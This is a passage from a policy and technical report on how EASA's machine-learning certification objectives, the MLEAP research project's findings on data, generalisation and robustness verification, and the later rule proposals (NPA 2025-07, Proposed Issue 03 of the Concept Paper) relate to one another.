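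Proofs are mostly local because they become much harder as the region grows. One type of tool, a solver, turns the network's calculations into constraints and searches for an input that breaks the property. Many networks contain units that pass on positive values and block negative ones. Most units do the same thing throughout a small region, but in a large one many could pass on values for some inputs and block them for others, and the solver may have to consider each combination. With 50 such units, there can be up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a million billion.

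Another technique, abstract interpretation, avoids this by calculating with ranges that are certain to contain the true values but may be wider than necessary. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but a method that tracks only ranges puts it between −1 and 1. Such errors build up from layer to layer and grow with the region, until the ranges are too wide to show whether the model is safe. More detailed representations reduce the error but take more computation.

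Stating what to prove is also a problem for images. Engineers can write a formula that covers every image within 1% of a given one, but not one that covers every photograph of a dented aircraft.

ACAS Xu is an exception because it has few inputs, so engineers can try to cover its whole ODD region by region. They can also use reachability analysis, which follows the network and the aircraft together over time. It calculates a set containing every position the drone could reach and checks whether any of them is too close to the other aircraft.

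The consortium tried the methods on its aviation cases and on public examples from the space, automotive and healthcare sectors. For one image network, it counted the cases it could prove stable under disturbances such as radiation and halo effects. The consortium reports that its experiments confirmed and extended the findings of ForMuLA, a 2023 study of formal methods by EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace. Numalis, which led this part of MLEAP, had a commercial interest in the comparison because it develops Saimple, a verification tool that uses abstract interpretation.

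Galibert and colleagues recommend combining the methods. For example, an applicant could use statistical tests to search widely for weak points and formal proofs to examine the regions around them. The researchers concluded that EASA's robustness and stability requirements are workable in practice, but did not establish how much robustness is enough. EASA leaves it to applicants to propose acceptable levels under LM-02, because these depend on the application.

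MLEAP supplied less evidence for IMP-10 because it ran no use case on aircraft hardware. The consortium considers statistical and formal methods suitable for checking the stability of an inference model, but an applicant would have to repeat any proof on the converted model or show that the conversion does not affect the proof.

### What remained open in May 2024

| Objective | What EASA expected from MLEAP | What MLEAP delivered | Remaining gap |
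|---|---|---|---|
| DM-07: verify the data | More methods for completeness and representativeness, with criteria for using them | Trials of the four methods in Issue 02 and several others; a selection grid; advice on when to use them | No absolute test of whether data are good enough; few methods for speech |
| LM-04: provide generalisation bounds | Help in refining the anticipated MOC | A review and trials of bounds, with precise results for moderately sized networks | No conclusive bounds for deep networks |
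| LM-14: verify the bounds | Help in refining the anticipated MOC | Comparisons of bounds before and after training | Little value in checking a bound that is too loose |
| LM-13: verify the trained model's robustness | Help in refining the anticipated MOC | A comparison of three types of methods, with trials on aviation and other cases | Mostly local proofs; no general level of sufficient robustness |
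| IMP-10: verify the inference model's robustness | Help in refining the anticipated MOC | An assessment of which methods suit inference models | No trials of the use cases on aircraft hardware |

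## From research findings to proposed rules

Because these methods were missing, EASA did not expect in Issue 02 to accept machine learning in items at IDAL A or B, the two most demanding levels for aircraft equipment, or at the equivalent levels for air traffic software. It also limited unsupervised learning to the lowest levels and ruled out learning in service. A company could seek approval for a model whose failure would be a nuisance or a moderate hazard, but not for one whose failure could cause a crash, however well the model did in tests.

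Testing can't make up for missing methods at the top levels. A catastrophic failure has to be "extremely improbable" (less than one per billion hours of operation). To show this with 99% confidence by testing alone, a company would have to run the system for about 4.6 billion hours (ln 100 ÷ 10⁻⁹), or roughly 525,000 years, without such a failure. Conventional software avoids this problem through development assurance. Learning assurance is meant to do the same for trained models, but it can do so only if its methods work.

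Some engineers work around the problem with hybrid designs, such as the ACAS Xu controller with its fallback tables. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) calls this kind of design a "safety net". A system that looks for dents in photographs has no such fallback tables.

### The intended route

A research finding can become part of EASA's rules in four stages. First, researchers test a method and report on it. EASA then lists the method in the Concept Paper as an anticipated means of compliance (MOC). Next, a standards body includes it in an industry standard. Finally, EASA issues formal specifications with acceptable means of compliance (AMC) and guidance material (GM). Because GM only helps to explain a requirement, a method from MLEAP would be much more useful to applicants as AMC than as GM.

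Conventional software followed the last two stages. Industry groups wrote the standard DO-178C, and EASA recognised it in AMC 20-115D.

In practice, the stages overlap. In Issue 02, EASA planned to complete the anticipated MOC using research such as MLEAP, discussions in certification projects, and progress on industry standards. A manufacturer's project could therefore supply a method before researchers had studied it.

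### RMT.0742 and the EU AI Act

The formal stage is rulemaking task RMT.0742. EASA's terms of reference for the task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, describe it as a response to the EU AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk AI, including risk management, data governance, human oversight and robustness. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that new aviation rules on AI must take these requirements into account.

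Two of the Act's requirements overlap with MLEAP's work. Article 10 requires data sets to be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete, and Article 15 requires robustness. The properties that MLEAP tried to measure therefore have a basis in EU law, which the Concept Paper alone could not provide. But the Act does not specify how to measure them for an aircraft system.

EASA divided RMT.0742 into four subtasks:

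1. Propose a framework for trustworthy AI in aviation.
2. Write generic AMC and GM to go with it.
3. Adapt the rules for the aviation domains that Article 108 names.
4. Adapt the rules for other domains, such as aerodromes.

EASA lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that it intends to amend, covering areas from the certification of new aircraft to the licensing of air traffic controllers.

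EASA based all of this work on Issue 02, so the drafters started with the four data methods from MLEAP's interim report but none of its findings on generalisation or robustness. They were free to add later findings, although the terms of reference do not mention MLEAP or ask them to.

### NPA 2025-07

EASA published its first proposal under the task, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. An NPA is a draft on which anyone can comment before EASA decides on the final text. EASA describes this one as a new set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. Part A explains the proposal, and part B contains the specifications, called DS.AI, with their AMC and GM.

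The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). It is generic, so the same specifications are meant to serve an aircraft manufacturer and an air traffic control provider. EASA plans a second NPA to connect the specifications to the existing rules for each domain. Until they are connected, no domain rule requires applicants to meet this description of trustworthy AI.

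In *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale trade press article, EASA explains the proposal's learning assurance requirements. An organisation has to define each AI system's operational domain and make sure the training, validation and test data accurately represent it. The data sets have to be traceable and independent of each other, with quality controls and labels where necessary. The organisation also has to verify performance and robustness before the system enters service, then monitor it against measurable indicators. If the model needs to change, developers retrain it offline and introduce the new version through a controlled process.

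These requirements closely follow the W-shaped process. The monitoring is especially relevant to MLEAP's unfinished work on representativeness, because operational data could show how often each situation occurs.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, worries that the rules could be too permissive. It told Halldale that regulators should certify AI to the same standards as any other aviation system and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. If EASA applied the objection to black boxes literally, it would exclude most deep neural networks from those uses, including the kinds that MLEAP used for speech and inspection. It is reasonable to require the same level of safety from AI as from other systems, but regulators can't certify it using the same methods.

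Industry took part in the drafting. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the rulemaking group included Boeing, Thales, Amazon and the simulator maker CAE, as well as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) gives the consultation period as three months, but EASA's comment tool lists a closing date of 10 March 2026, four months after the start. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the proposal was still awaiting EASA's responses to the comments. The second NPA, planned for 2026, had not yet appeared either.

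### Proposed Issue 03

While the NPA was under review, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) calls it the final Concept Paper planned under Roadmap 2.0. The draft adds Level 3, in which the human user may be remote or absent. It also adds two families of techniques: reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge.

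Both additions go beyond what MLEAP studied. The consortium designed its pipeline for supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, developers may have no fixed data set to check for completeness, because the model generates much of its training data by acting in a simulator. An applicant would have to show that the simulated scenarios cover the ODD, and MLEAP's trials on recordings, images and tables help with that only indirectly.

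The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026) summarises the opening chapters of the draft. In those chapters, EASA acknowledges that nobody can exhaustively verify a learning system, so it aims for uncertainty that developers can limit and manage. It treats the operational domain and the ODD as a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer may be unable to trace an output to a requirement, but can show that it occurred within conditions for which the system was designed and tested. If the ODD stands in for traceability, evidence that the data cover it becomes even more important.

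The draft also allows for service experience. A company could run a system in "shadow operations" to collect data under real conditions. That data might provide some of the evidence that MLEAP could not get from fixed data sets.

### Whether MLEAP's findings reached either draft

EASA's public accounts of NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 leave it unclear whether either draft cites MLEAP, keeps the four data methods or fills the gaps that Issue 02 left for generalisation and robustness. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists both drafts and MLEAP among its recent work. It calls the project's topics "central to making AI assurance practicable for aviation", but does not say that either draft uses any MLEAP method.

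The data verification requirement behind DM-07 gives some idea of what has changed. The descriptions of the two later drafts paraphrase the requirement, so they show its aim but not its exact wording.

| Document | What applicants should show about their data | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Issue 02, March 2024 | The data meet their requirements, including completeness and representativeness | Four from MLEAP's interim report, among others |
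| NPA 2025-07, November 2025, as EASA described it to Halldale | Training, validation and test data accurately represent the operating conditions | Unsettled |
| Proposed Issue 03, June 2026, as mefby summarises it | The training data, scenarios or knowledge base are correct, complete and representative | Unsettled |

The aim has barely changed, which suggests that EASA kept the requirement despite MLEAP's difficulty in measuring completeness. Applicants still need to know which methods EASA will accept and how much evidence is enough.

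There are faint signs that the language on generalisation has loosened. LM-04 calls for quantifiable guarantees, while mefby mentions only evidence that a model generalises to new situations. The September paper suggests that authorities ask how a developer verifies "generalisation and robustness properties", without mentioning a numerical bound. Neither text is good evidence that EASA has relaxed LM-04, because one is a summary for non-experts and the other is advice to authorities outside the EU.

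### What happened to the criticality limits

EASA told Halldale that the NPA initially limits the criticality of AI systems and prevents continuous learning in safety-related ones. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an unofficial blog post on a website about drone rules, gives a more detailed account.

| Restriction | Issue 02 | NPA 2025-07 | Proposed Issue 03 |
|---|---|---|---|
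| Critical functions | No items at IDAL A or B, or the air traffic equivalents | No systems that could fail catastrophically, according to 120magl | Strict limits for off-the-shelf models, according to mefby; otherwise unsettled |
| Unsupervised learning | Lowest levels only | Included, but the permitted levels are unsettled | Unsettled |
| Learning in service | Not accepted | Not accepted | Unsettled |

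The first row may contain an important change that is easy to miss. Level A is for items whose failure could be catastrophic, and level B is for the next most serious category. If the NPA excludes only functions whose failure could be catastrophic, it could allow some that Issue 02 excluded. 120magl also reports that the NPA uses assurance levels from AL2 to AL6, which suggests that EASA left out a top level for systems it will not yet accept. But the post does not explain how these levels correspond to IDAL A to D, so it is unclear whether EASA would allow machine learning at level B.

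Proposed Issue 03 would also let applicants claim what EASA calls a "net safety benefit". Certification is normally based on what happens when a system fails, with no credit for accidents the system might prevent. According to mefby, an EASA board could lower an AI system's required assurance level by one if the applicant shows that the system makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failures, and the level could not fall below a set minimum.

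A collision warning that normally needed level B evidence might then need only level C. If Issue 02's limits still applied, this reduction could make the system eligible for EASA's consideration, but only if EASA applied the limits after the reduction. The applicant would still have to prove the benefit, which requires knowing how the model performs in operation. Weak evidence of generalisation would therefore also weaken the case for a lower assurance level.

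### The industry standard

EUROCAE, a European standards organisation for aviation equipment, and its US-based partner SAE International are writing a standard for machine learning. Their joint group, WG-114/G-34, plans to publish it under two numbers, ED-324 and ARP6983. The standard is meant to set out a process for developing and certifying AI in safety-related aviation products, using a concept of the ODD similar to EASA's.

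In November 2025, *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* gave 2026 as the expected year of first publication for the group's standard. It is unclear whether the group has kept to that date. 120magl reports that EASA aligns its proposed rules with the group's work on learning assurance, so the standard could eventually do for machine learning what DO-178C does for conventional software.

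A standard would help most with the process, by setting out which plans to write, which records to keep and which checks to repeat after a change. It can't supply a mathematical result that researchers don't have. If the group calls for generalisation bounds, developers of deep networks will face the same problem as under LM-04. If the group accepts other evidence, such as statistical tests or simulation, EASA will have to decide whether that evidence also meets the agency's objective.

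*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* also argues that no regulatory guidelines cover the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives. This overstates the gap, since Issue 02 lists methods for checking data. But the criticism is fair for the ODD, because EASA expects applicants to define it but doesn't prescribe a format. The study proposes a table-based language for defining the ODD and tries it on a collision avoidance system. The standards group and EASA can draw on such work as well as on MLEAP.

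### General rules or case-by-case approval

The FAA has also issued initial guidance on AI, but it relies more on deciding what evidence is needed project by project. In its 2024 AI roadmap, it favours introducing AI gradually, so that experience with lower-risk uses can inform the approval of more critical ones.

Critics can therefore object that EASA writes general requirements before anyone has shown how to meet them all. For example, a company with a deep network that looks for aircraft damage in photographs would need a generalisation guarantee under EASA's framework, but MLEAP could not usefully provide one for such networks. A regulator that started with the individual case could accept less evidence about the model if a human inspector checked every photograph. It could then write general rules based on what worked.

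EASA can reply that companies spend years developing an aircraft system and need to know early what evidence to collect. A company that learns late that its data sets should have been independent may have to start again. Common requirements also make it easier to treat competitors equally. EASA's framework leaves room for individual cases, since the agency already uses special conditions and Certification Review Items, adjusts its demands to the risk and lets applicants propose alternative methods. Article 108 also gives it a legal reason to write rules.

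The two agencies are closer than this contrast suggests. The FAA took part in the group behind the NPA. Ryan (2026), in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*, reports that in June 2026 the agencies also announced regular leadership reviews of certification pathways and flight deck automation, although these reviews are not specific to AI.

EASA's reply is convincing on planning, because a company can use even an incomplete list of objectives to decide which records to keep. It is weaker on methods, because where EASA has no accepted way to meet an objective, the applicant has to negotiate what evidence its project needs, much as it would with the FAA. EASA's general rules will offer a clear advantage to a company developing a deep network only once the rules include methods that work for such networks.
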